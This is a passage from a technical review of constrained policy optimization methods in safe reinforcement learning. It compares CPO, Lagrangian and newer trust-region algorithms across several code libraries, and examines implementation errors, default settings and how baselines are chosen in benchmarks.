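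The cost limit also has to match the discounting. A cost of 0.025 per step adds up to 25 over 1,000 steps without discounting, but to only about 2.5 if γ is 0.99. The code for CVPO, another constrained method, does this conversion explicitly. According to its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, it needs episodes of fixed length for a stable estimate, so its developers changed the simulated tasks to end only at the step limit.

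OmniSafe's CPO code contains no such conversion. It sets c to the average episode cost minus the limit but computes b from the average over steps. FSRL divides the cost advantages by their standard deviation, then adds the change in the per-step average directly to the episode cost.

With 1,000-step episodes, this mismatch makes CPO do little more than switch between ordinary TRPO steps and recovery steps. Suppose a step inside the trust region can change episode cost by at most 10. The program calculates √(2δs) as 0.01, or 0.02 if it also divides by a σ_c of 0.5. If the policy is 1 below the limit, the program therefore treats the limit as out of reach and takes an ordinary TRPO step, which can put cost 9 over. If the policy is 1 above the limit, the program takes a full recovery step that ignores reward. The constrained solution, which is the central idea of CPO, applies only within 0.01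 or 0.02 of the limit.

The line search does not restore the missing condition. For a policy 2 below the limit, it allows the surrogate to rise by 2 per step, or 2,000 per episode in raw units. Above the limit, it only checks whether the surrogate rises, so the scale doesn't matter. The recovery step doesn't depend on scale either, because its length depends only on the trust region.

The OmniSafe file also appears to have a sign error. The appendix to "Constrained Policy Optimization" gives the solution for minimizing gᵀx, where the multiplier is (c/t − r)/s. OmniSafe maximizes, which requires a plus sign, but keeps the minus. FSRL also maximizes but reverses the sign of b, which makes the same formula correct.

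In the two-parameter example, the OmniSafe formula gives ν = 0 and therefore the TRPO step. If the units matched, the line search would shorten this step to 64 percent of its length, and the predicted gain in reward would be 3.2 instead of 4.9. If cost were 2 above the limit, the code would again produce the TRPO step, but the line search would reject it at every length and the policy would not change.

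The mismatch in units mostly hides this error because it means the affected formula rarely runs. Correcting only the units could therefore make the results worse. OmniSafe logs which case applied at each update, so users can check how often their agent took a constrained step.

### Explanations for the contradiction

Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to approximation errors and infer that their tasks were harder than those on which CPO had succeeded. The cost equation shows why such errors could hurt CPO more than a Lagrangian method. If every update leaves cost 5 higher than predicted, CPO settles 5 above the limit even with k = 1. The excess persists because CPO's multiplier, unlike λ, does not accumulate earlier violations.

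The theory behind CPO does not rule out errors of this size. Achiam and colleagues proved that after an exact CPO update,

J_c ≤ d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With their settings (δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995), the second term is about 5,600 times ε. For a limit of 10, an ε above 0.034 pushes the bound past 200, which is the highest discounted cost possible at 1 per step. The guarantee is then empty.

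Sampling error was probably larger in 2019 as well. The Ant-Circle batches contained 200 episodes and the Point-Circle batches at least 769, while the Safety Gym batches for Point and Car contained 30. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 30, the standard error of their average is 5.5 for 30 episodes and 2.1 for 200. CPO reacts fully to each measurement, whereas a slowly changing λ averages over many. But sampling noise is as likely to make cost look too high as too low, so it explains swings around the limit better than a cost that stays above it.

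The differences between robots only partly support the idea that harder tasks caused CPO's violations. CPO's normalized violation was 1.07 on Doggo and about 0.35 on Point and Car. But Point is about as simple as the point mass with which CPO met the limit almost exactly in 2017. Learning to walk cannot explain the violations on Point, though random layouts and moving obstacles could.

The 2019 benchmark also omitted the failure predictor, which had given CPO a safety margin. If the robot spends 10 steps per episode near the edge of the safe zone with a predicted risk of 0.5, the predictor adds 5 to its cost, so a limit of 10 leaves room for only 5 actual violations. This margin could offset a constant error of 5. The predictor also gives the agent a signal before it incurs any cost, which makes a rare cost easier to learn from.

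Omitting the predictor is unlikely to explain the whole reversal. In 2017, CPO met the limit on Point-Gather without a predictor, although episodes there lasted only 15 steps. The Lagrangian methods in Safety Gym also had no predictor, yet they came much closer to the limit than CPO did.

The Lagrangian baseline may have been stronger in 2019 than in 2017. Achiam and colleagues tried only two learning rates for the multiplier, and the cost spike in Ant-Circle shows that the multiplier adjusted too slowly at a critical point. Ray and colleagues tuned each class of algorithm by hand. The 2017 paper also emphasized cost throughout training, where a spike counts heavily, while the final violation score in Safety Gym does not count an early spike.

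CPO could therefore be steadier and still break the limit more often. In SafePO's benchmark, CPO's episode costs were more concentrated than those of the Lagrangian methods, but it violated the limit more frequently. PPO-Lagrangian oscillated strongly but had a lower cost overall. OmniSafe's *Case Study* likewise found that both methods pursued high reward and that violations fluctuated more with PPO-Lagrangian. SafePO and OmniSafe are sister libraries, so their findings are not fully independent.

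Of the explanations for the 2019 Safety Gym results, an implementation error has the least direct evidence. The unit mismatches in OmniSafe and FSRL show that such an error is easy to make, but both libraries are newer than those results. Ray and colleagues' paper doesn't describe how their program converted advantages to episode cost, so it neither supports nor excludes a mismatch. Running the same CPO program on Safety Gym with and without the failure predictor, and with correct and incorrect units, would separate these explanations. Neither paper includes that experiment.

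Approximation error combined with CPO's lack of memory seems the most likely main cause. It explains why CPO stayed above the limit while Lagrangian methods, trained on the same tasks and also without a predictor, did not. The missing predictor and a better-tuned competing method probably widened the gap.

### Later trust-region methods

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) introduced PCPO, a variant of CPO that takes a step for reward, then projects the result back onto the set of policies that meet the cost condition. This avoids updates for which CPO's optimization problem has no solution. The paper reports reward and constraint satisfaction comparable to or better than earlier methods. Projection by KL divergence worked better on some tasks, and projection by ordinary distance between parameters worked better on others. However, projection doesn't help if the program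 misjudges which policies meet the limit, and in SafePO, PCPO behaved much like CPO.

OmniSafe's *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* describes FOCOPS, a response to three sources of error in CPO: sampling, the linear and quadratic approximations, and the conjugate gradient method. FOCOPS first computes the best new action probabilities without regard to the network, then trains the network towards them using only ordinary gradients, so it doesn't need H, damping or conjugate gradients. It still needs cost advantages from samples, so sampling error remains. According to SafePO, its behaviour falls between that of CPO and PPO-Lagrangian.

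*KFCPO* (2025) keeps H but approximates it with small matrices for each layer of the network, which a program can invert directly. In Safety-Gymnasium tasks run with OmniSafe, it earned 10.3 to 50.2 percent more return than the best baseline that respected the cost limit. It also changes how reward and cost gradients combine as the agent approaches the limit, so the better inverse may not account for the whole gain.

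*Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) makes the most fundamental change. Its algorithm, C-TRPO, redefines the distance between policies so that the trust region contains only safe ones. In theory, this guarantees that the agent meets the limit throughout training. In the experiments, C-TRPO reduced violations but did not eliminate them, and it kept returns competitive. An implementation still has to estimate the safe region's boundary from recorded costs, and an error in units would move that boundary as it does in CPO.

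## The same constrained algorithms in different libraries

Ray and colleagues found that CPO exceeds its cost limit, but they tested only the CPO implementation in the Safety Starter Agents. *Safety-Gymnasium* introduced SafePO, a library of 16 safe reinforcement learning algorithms, and compared four of them with older implementations on the same ten tasks. For constrained methods, this comparison is the closest equivalent to the study of five PPO implementations on Atari games.

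The SafePO team took the older implementations from three sources. The Safety Starter Agents supplied CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian. RL-Safety-Algorithms, a codebase by Sven Gronauer of the Technical University of Munich, supplied CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian. The third source was the original code for FOCOPS, the first-order alternative to CPO.

### Ten tasks and one ratio

Four of the tasks are navigation tasks, in which a Point or Car robot must reach goals or press buttons. In the other six, a MuJoCo robot such as Hopper or Humanoid earns reward for running but has to respect a speed limit. The cost limit d is 25 throughout. Like Ray and colleagues, the paper divides each return by that of an unconstrained PPO agent. It divides each cost by the limit, so a normalized cost of 1 puts an agent exactly at the limit. To summarize each program, the paper divides its average return by its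 average cost over the ten tasks. For CPO in SafePO, with the navigation tasks first, the calculation is:

return = (0.08 + 0.78 + 0.12 + 0.78 + 0.52 + 0.40 + 0.73 + 0.71 + 0.51 + 0.39) / 10 = 0.502

cost = (1.75 + 1.63 + 1.61 + 1.10 + 0.56 + 0.23 + 0.48 + 0.01 + 0.82 + 0.81) / 10 = 0.900

ratio = 0.502 / 0.900 = 0.56

The next table gives the published ratios, along with columns calculated from the published scores for each task. The average excess is the mean of max(0, cost − 1), so it counts only cost above the limit.

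| Algorithm | Codebase | Return | Cost | Ratio | Tasks over the limit | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | SafePO | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 4 | 0.21 |
| CPO | Safety Starter Agents | 0.46 | 1.73 | 0.27 | 7 | 0.82 |
| CPO | RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.25 | 1.49 | 0.17 | 5 | 0.59 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | SafePO | 0.52 | 1.02 | 0.51 | 5 | 0.19 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Safety Starter Agents | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.08 |
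| TRPO-Lagrangian | RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 2 | 0.04 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | SafePO | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 3 | 0.09 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Safety Starter Agents | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 2 | 0.04 |
| FOCOPS | SafePO | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 4 | 0.14 |
| FOCOPS | original program | 0.64 | 1.66 | 0.39 | 4 | 0.97 |

SafePO has the best ratio for all four algorithms, but the ratio is a poor measure of success on a constrained task. The goal is to get as much reward as possible with a cost of at most 1, so a cost of 0.5 is no better than 0.9. An agent with a return of 0.7 and a cost of 0.95 solves the task better than one with a return of 0.5 and a cost of 0.5, but its ratio is lower (0.74 versus 1.0).

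SafePO's two Lagrangian methods earn more return than the older versions, but they also exceed the limit on more tasks and by more on average. SafePO's CPO is better than the older version on every measure in the table.

The ratios are also sensitive to small errors. The comparison lists a cost of 0.68 for SafePO's FOCOPS on Walker2d, but the paper's main results list 0.16, which matches the raw cost of 3.93. Using 0.16 instead raises the FOCOPS ratio from 0.52 to 0.56, the same as CPO's.

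### A reversal that rests on one task

The ranking of CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian depends on the codebase. CPO has the higher ratio in SafePO (0.56 to 0.51) but the lower one in the Safety Starter Agents and RL-Safety-Algorithms. The choice of codebase changes CPO's ratio by up to 0.39, three times the 0.13 gap between the best and worst of SafePO's four algorithms. The ratio varies less for PPO-Lagrangian (0.23) and TRPO-Lagrangian (0.11).

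The reversal is fragile, however. In SafePO, TRPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 2.38 on Humanoid, by far its worst result. Leaving out Humanoid puts TRPO-Lagrangian ahead of CPO in all three codebases:

| Ratio without Humanoid | SafePO | Safety Starter Agents | RL-Safety-Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

A single training run may have caused that high cost. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* benchmark page reports almost the same result for TRPO-Lagrangian on Humanoid, with a raw cost of 59.6 and a standard deviation of 117.4. Its benchmark script uses five seeds. Four runs with a cost of about 1 and one with a cost of about 294 would produce this average and deviation. If something similar happened in SafePO, one failed run reversed the ranking of two algorithms.

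Even without the Humanoid task, the choice of codebase has a larger effect than the choice of algorithm. CPO's ratio varies by 0.33 between codebases, while the ratios of SafePO's four algorithms differ by 0.12.

OmniSafe's benchmark includes all ten tasks with the same limit, so it allows a rough repetition of the SafePO results. Dividing its returns by those of its own PPO gives these ratios:

| | SafePO | OmniSafe |
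|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| FOCOPS | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Three of the four ratios agree to two decimals. The same group at Peking University develops both libraries, so the agreement is weak evidence of how an independent program would perform. PPO-Lagrangian has the best ratio in SafePO, but CPO has the best in OmniSafe. Most of the change in PPO-Lagrangian's ratio comes from the Car robot's Button task, where its raw cost was 11.9 in SafePO and 55.5 (standard deviation 89.6) in OmniSafe. If OmniSafe had matched SafePO's cost on that task, its ratio for PPO-Lagrangian would be 0.67 instead of 0.53.

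The original comparison gives no standard deviations, and its caption mentions only ten evaluations and "over 3 seeds". With so few runs, a difference of 0.05 or even 0.1 between two ratios is weak evidence that one algorithm is better.

### Speed tasks

The results are clearer when the speed and navigation tasks are considered separately. The next table shows the average return on the six speed tasks.

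| | SafePO | Safety Starter Agents | RL-Safety-Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.55 | 0.30 | no test |
| FOCOPS | 0.55 | no test | no test |

Switching algorithms within either SafePO or the Safety Starter Agents changes the return by at most 0.03, while the same algorithm's return differs by about 0.25 between the two codebases. Engstrom and colleagues summarized the same pattern with ACLI and AAI in their ablation, but it is more pronounced here. The gap remains without Humanoid, with returns of 0.51 to 0.54 in SafePO and 0.35 to 0.37 in the Safety Starter Agents.

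The speed limit probably explains why SafePO's four algorithms earn such similar returns. A robot that has to stay below a fixed speed can earn only so much, and all four may have come near that maximum. The Safety Starter Agents implementations did not come near it, yet their average cost was lower than SafePO's only with TRPO-Lagrangian. Their low returns therefore seem to come more from slow or failed learning than from greater caution.

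Humanoid is the most extreme case. The table gives the normalized return, with the normalized cost in brackets.

| Humanoid | SafePO | Safety Starter Agents | RL-Safety-Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.71 (0.01) | 0.05 (0.19) | 0.36 (0.83) |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.72 (2.38) | 0.05 (0.01) | 0.71 (0.79) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.72 (0.76) | 0.07 (0.09) | no test |

All three algorithms failed in the Safety Starter Agents, including the two that don't use CPO's update, so the cause must be something they share, such as how the program prepares observations or trains its value networks. The most likely cause is missing observation normalization, given its large effect on Humanoid in the unconstrained experiments.

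The agents' low cost on this task does not mean they learned to be safe. A humanoid that falls over almost immediately earns little reward and never runs fast enough to break the speed limit. On this task alone, the older TRPO-Lagrangian would have a return-to-cost ratio of 0.05/0.01 = 5, compared with 0.30 for the SafePO version that learned to run.

The TRPO-Lagrangian in RL-Safety-Algorithms matched SafePO's return on Humanoid, but its CPO earned only half as much. The cause is probably in the CPO update or its settings, because a problem shared by the whole codebase would have lowered TRPO-Lagrangian's return too. *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) tested KL limits of up to 0.01 for TRPO-Lagrangian but only up to 0.001 for CPO. A tenfold lower KL limit makes each policy step about a third as long, so CPO would learn more slowly if the SafePO team kept values in these ranges.

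For FOCOPS, the original program did better than SafePO on the speed tasks. It had an average return of 0.60 and stayed within the cost limit on all six, while SafePO's version exceeded it on Swimmer. On the navigation tasks, however, the original's average cost was 3.4 times the limit. The overall ratios of 0.52 and 0.39 do not show this difference. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023) report in *OmniSafe* that the speed tasks come from the paper that introduced FOCOPS, so its developers probably chose settings that suit those tasks.

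### The backbones change places too

The unconstrained algorithms are just as sensitive to the library. Ji and colleagues compared OmniSafe's PPO and TRPO with those in Tianshou and Stable Baselines3 on the speed tasks, without enforcing the limit. The table gives the average returns, with PPO first.

| PPO / TRPO | OmniSafe | Tianshou | Stable Baselines3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,296 / 4,362 | 2,607 / 2,521 | 1,781 / 3,234 |
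| HalfCheetah | 3,507 / 3,313 | 6,299 / 4,256 | 5,075 / 7,185 |
| Hopper | 2,680 / 2,698 | 1,835 / 1,347 | 839 / 2,467 |
| Humanoid | 1,106 / 1,462 | 677 / 749 | 763 / 2,828 |
| Swimmer | 113 / 105 | 38 / 37 | 274 / 259 |
| Walker2d | 3,806 / 4,100 | 3,748 / 3,373 | 3,304 / 4,228 |

PPO has the higher average return on five of the six tasks in Tianshou, and TRPO on five of the six in Stable Baselines3. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Tianshou also lists the same Walker2d result, to the second decimal, for TRPO and another algorithm, natural policy gradient, so one of the two may be a copying error. The largest gaps are harder to attribute to chance or error. On Hopper, TRPO's average return was almost three times PPO's in Stable Baselines3, while the two were level in OmniSafe.

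Tuning may account for part of this. Ji and colleagues note that Stable Baselines3 uses separate settings for each task, whereas OmniSafe uses one set for all tasks. Whatever the cause, a researcher who chose TRPO-Lagrangian over PPO-Lagrangian, believing TRPO to be the stronger base algorithm, might choose differently after trying another library.

### Navigation tasks

CPO exceeded the cost limit on all four navigation tasks in every codebase. The table gives its normalized cost, with OmniSafe's benchmark as a fourth column.

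| CPO's cost | SafePO | Safety Starter Agents | RL-Safety-Algorithms | OmniSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Goal | 1.63 | 2.49 | 1.25 | 1.73 |
| Car, Button | 1.75 | 3.65 | 3.30 | 1.51 |
| Point, Goal | 1.10 | 1.99 | 2.05 | 1.15 |
| Point, Button | 1.61 | 3.01 | 3.25 | 1.60 |

The violations on the Point robot's Goal task in SafePO and OmniSafe are small enough to be due to chance, but some of the others are harder to explain that way. TRPO-Lagrangian also had a lower cost than CPO in all 12 direct comparisons within the first three codebases. The finding by Ray and colleagues that CPO violates the limit more than a Lagrangian method does on such tasks therefore holds in different codebases, although the size of the violation varies from 10 to 265 percent of the limit.

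The programs are not independent, so their agreement does not show that CPO's formula is at fault. The SafePO team checked its code line by line against established open-source versions, so the same mistake could carry over from one library to the next. Gronauer also followed Ray and colleagues in leaving out the failure predictor that gave CPO a safety margin in 2017.

An older implementation of PPO-Lagrangian can outperform a newer one. On the Point robot's Goal task, the older version in the Safety Starter Agents had a return of 0.66 and a cost of 0.77, which was within the limit, while SafePO's version had a return of 0.47 and a cost of 1.50.

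Safety Gym's ranking rule places any agent that meets the limit above any that does not. By that rule, the older PPO-Lagrangian wins all four navigation tasks and Walker2d, and SafePO wins the other five tasks. The two programs therefore tie, although their ratios are 0.64 and 0.41. Two of the older program's wins are narrow, with returns of 0.02 against 0.01 on the Car robot's Button task and 0.47 against 0.44 on Walker2d.

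The larger networks in the Safety Starter Agents might help on navigation tasks, where a robot has many lidar readings to process. But the Safety Starter Agents' TRPO-Lagrangian also had larger networks, and it did slightly worse than SafePO's version on the Point robot's Goal task. Chance could also explain the difference. OmniSafe reports a standard deviation of 35 for PPO-Lagrangian's raw cost on this task. If that is mostly variation between seeds, the average of three runs has a standard error of about 20, which is larger than the difference of 18 between the two programs.

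### A benchmark in which CPO met its limit

Gronauer tested the algorithms in RL-Safety-Algorithms himself, on 16 tasks with a ball, a car, a drone and a four-legged robot. CPO met the limit on 13 tasks and exceeded it by more than 5 percent on only one. TRPO-Lagrangian also met the limit on 13 and had a higher average return, at 0.48 times that of unconstrained TRPO compared with 0.35 for CPO. CPO in the same codebase reached 3.3 times the limit in the SafePO comparison, but these results show that it could stay close to the limit on other tasks with other settings.

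Gronauer attributes CPO's success to annealing the exploration noise, the random part of each action, linearly from 0.5 to zero during training. Noise can push a robot into a hazard even when its average action is safe, so reducing it can lower the cost with no further learning. Annealing also makes the end of training resemble the final test, which has no noise. Gronauer contrasts this with Ray and colleagues' benchmark, in which CPO overshot the cost limit with constant noise.

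The report does not compare CPO with and without annealing, so other differences could be responsible. Gronauer chose the best of nine settings for each task, averaging four seeds per setting. The KL limits for CPO ranged from 0.0001 to 0.001, while SafePO uses 0.01. At 0.0001, policy steps are a tenth as long as at 0.01, which makes CPO's linear approximation of cost more accurate. CPO's failure to meet the cost limit elsewhere may come partly from steps that are too long for its approximations.

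The same report contains a comparison of two very similar algorithms within one codebase. TRPO-Lagrangian and primal-dual optimization (PDO) both combine a trust region with a learned multiplier. In Gronauer's code, TRPO-Lagrangian has a line search and updates the multiplier by ordinary gradient descent, while PDO has no line search and uses Adam. On tasks in which a robot runs between two boundaries with a speed limit, their costs differed greatly:

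| Normalized cost | TRPO-Lagrangian | PDO |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.52 | 3.58 |
| Car | 0.87 | 3.94 |
| Drone | 1.60 | 5.72 |
| Four-legged robot | 0.61 | 0.48 |

Many papers would call both programs TRPO-Lagrangian. Achiam and colleagues' PDO from 2017 had a line search. The missing line search is a plausible cause of the overshoot, because cost on these tasks can pass the limit within a few updates, but the experiment also changed the multiplier's optimizer.

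### What the defaults could explain

The table below compares the libraries on the code-level choices that mattered in the unconstrained experiments. Its entries come from *Safety-Gymnasium* for SafePO, from Ray and colleagues and SourcePulse for the Safety Starter Agents, from Gronauer's report, from OmniSafe's *Base On-policy Algorithms*, and from the source code of FSRL. A dash marks a choice that these sources do not specify.

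| | SafePO | Safety Starter Agents | RL-Safety-Algorithms | OmniSafe | FSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation normalization | – | no | – | – | none in the agent |
| Annealing | – | – | action noise, to zero | – | none |
| Initialization | – | – | Kaiming uniform | – | orthogonal |
| Value loss | – | unclipped | – | optional weight penalty | unclipped |
| Gradient clipping | – | – | – | optional | off |
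| Hidden layers | 64 and 64 | 256 and 256 | 64 and 64 | – | 128 and 128 |

SafePO uses larger layers of 256 units for the Ant and Doggo robots in navigation tasks. *Safety-Gymnasium* also lists SafePO's learning rates, KL limits and multiplier settings, but not the first five choices in the table. Readers therefore cannot use the paper to check the most likely explanation for the Humanoid results, which is that SafePO normalizes observations and the Safety Starter Agents do not.

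Network size can be ruled out as the main reason for that failure. RL-Safety-Algorithms has the same small layers as SafePO, and its TRPO-Lagrangian did equally well on Humanoid, while the program with the largest layers failed. Value clipping is also an unlikely cause, since the Safety Starter Agents do not use it and Andrychowicz and colleagues found that it hurts performance. Initialization and annealing could matter, but the missing entries make this impossible to test against the scores.

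FSRL, which was not part of the SafePO comparison, includes a known improvement but leaves it off by default. According to a comment in its source code, which cites the study by Andrychowicz and colleagues, shrinking the policy's last layer helps performance. The option multiplies that layer's weights by 0.01. Experiments that use FSRL's default settings therefore omit one of the study's main recommendations.

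FSRL's defaults also differ between algorithms. Its KL limit is 0.01 for CPO and 0.001 for TRPO-Lagrangian, so CPO may take steps about three times as long. It trains the value networks for 10 iterations per update with CPO and 20 with TRPO-Lagrangian. Running both algorithms in one library removes many differences in code, but results with these defaults would still reflect differences in the KL limit and value training as well as in the algorithms.

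### One name for three multiplier updates

The codebases also implement Lagrangian methods differently. SafePO initializes the multiplier λ at 0.001 and updates it using Adam with a learning rate of 0.035. RL-Safety-Algorithms uses ordinary gradient descent for TRPO-Lagrangian, with a learning rate that Gronauer tuned between 0.001 and 0.1. In FSRL, PPOLagrangian and TRPOLagrangian both use PID control, with proportional, integral and derivative coefficients of 0.05, 0.0005 and 0.1.

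Suppose cost stays 20 above the limit, and gradient descent has a rate of 0.01 and starts from zero. Without the derivative term, which is zero while cost is steady, λ develops as follows:

| | After 1 update | After 10 updates | After 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafePO (Adam) | 0.04 | 0.35 | 3.5 |
| RL-Safety-Algorithms (gradient descent) | 0.20 | 2.0 | 20 |
| FSRL (PID) | 1.01 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

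FSRL's penalty multiplier rises first, but gradient descent eventually produces by far the largest multiplier. Once cost returns to the limit, FSRL's multiplier immediately drops by 1, while the multiplier under gradient descent does not change. The table compares only the multipliers, and the effective penalty also depends on how each program rescales its advantages.

The difference between the two optimizers grows with the violation. If a policy's cost rises to 294, 269 above the limit, gradient descent adds 2.7 to λ at each update, while Adam still adds about 0.035. This could explain why TRPO-Lagrangian in SafePO ended far above the cost limit on Humanoid, where the version with gradient descent had a cost of 0.79. Gronauer also observed that TRPO-Lagrangian's cost oscillated more with Adam than with gradient descent, though PDO's cost was lower with Adam.

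The choice of optimizer also affects SafePO's results for PID control. *Safety-Gymnasium* reports that PID control reduces oscillation compared with PPO-Lagrangian. With SafePO's PID coefficients of 0.1 and 0.01, a cost 20 above the limit immediately raises λ by 2.2, about 60 times as much as one Adam step. The experiment therefore compares a fast PID controller with a slow Adam update. In the comparison by Spoor and colleagues, the PID controller was the slower of the two and showed no consistent advantage.

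## How papers choose backbones, defaults and tuning for their baselines

To show that a new safe reinforcement learning method improves on earlier ones, researchers have to run the earlier ones as baselines. They choose the baselines' code and settings, and how much to tune those settings. Each choice can skew the comparison. The new method may have a stronger backbone, the baselines may run with defaults that suit a different cost limit, or the researchers may tune their own method more carefully.

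*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) is designed for tasks in which any violation is unacceptable. Each update must achieve a fraction β of the largest cost reduction possible inside the trust region, and can use the remaining freedom to raise reward. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares the costs of recent episodes with a reference distribution that represents safe behaviour. If the two are close enough, the method uses the next update to increase reward. Otherwise, it uses the update only to reduce cost.

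*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark with seven safe algorithms and plain TRPO in one library. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains a second, cautious policy that takes over when the main policy proposes too risky an action. *RECREG*'s main tests use tables of values instead of policy networks, so the table below covers only the other three papers.

| | SB-TRPO | SteinGate | GUARD |
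|---|---|---|---|
| Code for the baselines | SafePO | OmniSafe, plus one method's own code | its own library |
| Code for the new work | supplied with the paper | public | public |
| Random seeds | 5 | 6 | not in the main text |
| Policy networks | 64 and 64 units for all | the same for all | 64 and 64 tanh units for all |
| Normalization | not in the list of settings | OmniSafe's defaults | not in the main text |
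| Cost limit | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Tuning | a search over β, none for the baselines | none, except for one baseline | each method's special settings, number of trials not in the main text |

### Gains that come from the backbone

Suppose a paper combines a new safety mechanism with PPO code that normalizes observations. It compares the result with TRPO-Lagrangian from an older library that does not. Both agents have an average cost just below the limit. The new method earns a return of 15 and the baseline earns 10, so the paper reports a gain of 50 percent. Exchanging the backbones supplies the two missing numbers:

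| Return | Older TRPO code | Newer PPO code |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian multiplier | 10 | 16 |
| New safety mechanism | 9 | 15 |

On either backbone, the new mechanism scores 1 lower than the multiplier. The newer code adds 6, more than the whole gain from 10 to 15, but a reader who sees only those two scores cannot tell that the gain comes from the code.

Zhao and colleagues build every method in GUARD on TRPO, with the same networks, learning rate and KL limit, so a difference between CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian cannot come from additions that only PPO has. But we can't tell from GUARD whether the ranking would hold on PPO. Testing all eight algorithms on a second backbone across GUARD's 72 task configurations would take 576 runs per seed.

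The same settings can also suit one method better than another. Gronauer's CPO stayed close to its cost limit with unusually small KL limits. In GUARD, CPO and its variant PCPO kept their rewards high but became less safe on complex robots. A shared KL limit that is too loose for CPO could contribute to this.

SteinGate takes its policy updates from OmniSafe's CPO, and its main baselines have related backbones. They are CPO itself; EVO, which also extends OmniSafe's CPO and models the most costly episodes; and TRPO versions of Saute and Simmer, which add the remaining cost budget to the agent's observations. An appendix adds PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian, and PPO versions of Saute and Simmer to separate the effect of the optimizer from that of the safety mechanism. The PPO versions still exceeded the cost limit frequently, so the choice of TRPO for the main baselines doesn't explain SteinGate's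 advantage. But Chemingui and colleagues ran SteinGate only with CPO's update, so they didn't test whether its gate would work as well with PPO.

They also write that, with equal networks and settings, the remaining differences come only from the safety mechanisms. But two methods on the same backbone can still target different levels of safety. On the Point robot's Goal task, SteinGate kept 98.7 percent of late episodes within the cost limit of 25, while CPO kept only 25.8 percent. CPO targets an average cost of 25. A policy that met this target exactly, with costs spread evenly around the average, would exceed the limit in half of its episodes.

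SteinGate aims much lower. By default, its gate allows a reward update only if the risk of the reference distribution, plus a penalty for deviating from it, is at most 0.10. The settings listed for the risk function are 0.5 and 0.02. If these are the centre and width of a smooth step, an episode counts as risky once its cost passes half the limit. The default reference would then have a risk of about 0.11, which is above 0.10 even before the penalty is added.

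In that case, the gate could open only through a shortcut in the code, which uses the measured risk instead when almost no episode reaches the limit. In a batch of 16 episodes, only about one could have a cost above 12.5. Running CPO with a limit of about 12 would therefore test whether a stricter target alone produces the same safety. This would take 24 runs, with six seeds on each of SteinGate's four navigation tasks.

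Goodall and Belardinelli test RECREG mainly on tasks small enough to store a value for every state and action. RECREG learns these values by Q-learning, which estimates Q(s, a) directly and prefers the action with the highest estimate. They compare it with PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, all adapted to small tasks, but these baselines differ from RECREG in both learning algorithm and safety mechanism. They also compare it with Q-learning with a fixed penalty for violations, which better isolates the effect of the safety mechanism. On the Atari game Seaquest, RECREG and the baselines all build on DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and trains its policy on experience simulated by that model.

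### Defaults at a cost limit of zero

Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten methods from SafePO on seven tasks. They kept SafePO's default settings but set the cost limit to 0, compared with 25 in SafePO's own benchmark.

This changes how a Lagrangian method behaves. Wagner and colleagues point out that with a limit of zero, the multiplier λ can only rise, because cost cannot fall below zero. At SafePO's usual rate of about 0.035 per update, λ could reach 35 over the 1,000 updates of their experiment, leaving reward with less than 3 percent of the total weight.

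On the Point robot's Goal task, TRPO-Lagrangian ended with an average cost of 17. That cost would have lowered the multiplier λ under a limit of 25, but it kept raising λ under the limit of 0. TRPO-Lagrangian's return was only 0.11, while SB-TRPO earned 2.4 at almost the same cost. SB-TRPO therefore does far better than TRPO-Lagrangian with SafePO's defaults, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the gap would remain if λ had a lower learning rate or an upper bound.

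CPO has a related difficulty when the cost limit is zero. Any measured cost puts the policy over the limit, and CPO then ignores reward unless it calculates that a single step could bring cost back to zero. On the Car robot's Circle task, most of CPO's updates pointed at least 90 degrees away from the direction that raises reward fastest. If SafePO's CPO has the same unit mismatch as OmniSafe's, it would calculate that one step could not bring even a cost of 1 down to zero, so it would ignore reward for longer than a correct implementation would. CPO's negative rewards in this comparison could therefore come partly from its code.

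Wagner and colleagues reran four baselines with a limit of 15 to test the limit's effect. They scored each agent by its share of episodes without any violation and by its "safe reward", the average return with every unsafe episode counted as zero. The table shows the results for the Point robot's Goal task. RCPO is another Lagrangian method, and C-TRPO is the method whose trust region should contain only safe policies.

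| | Safe reward | Share of safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 1.6 | 0.68 |
| CPO, limit 0 | −1.3 | 0.86 |
| CPO, limit 15 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| RCPO, limit 0 | −0.01 | 0.85 |
| RCPO, limit 15 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| C-TRPO, limit 0 | −2.2 | 0.88 |
| C-TRPO, limit 15 | 1.2 | 0.66 |

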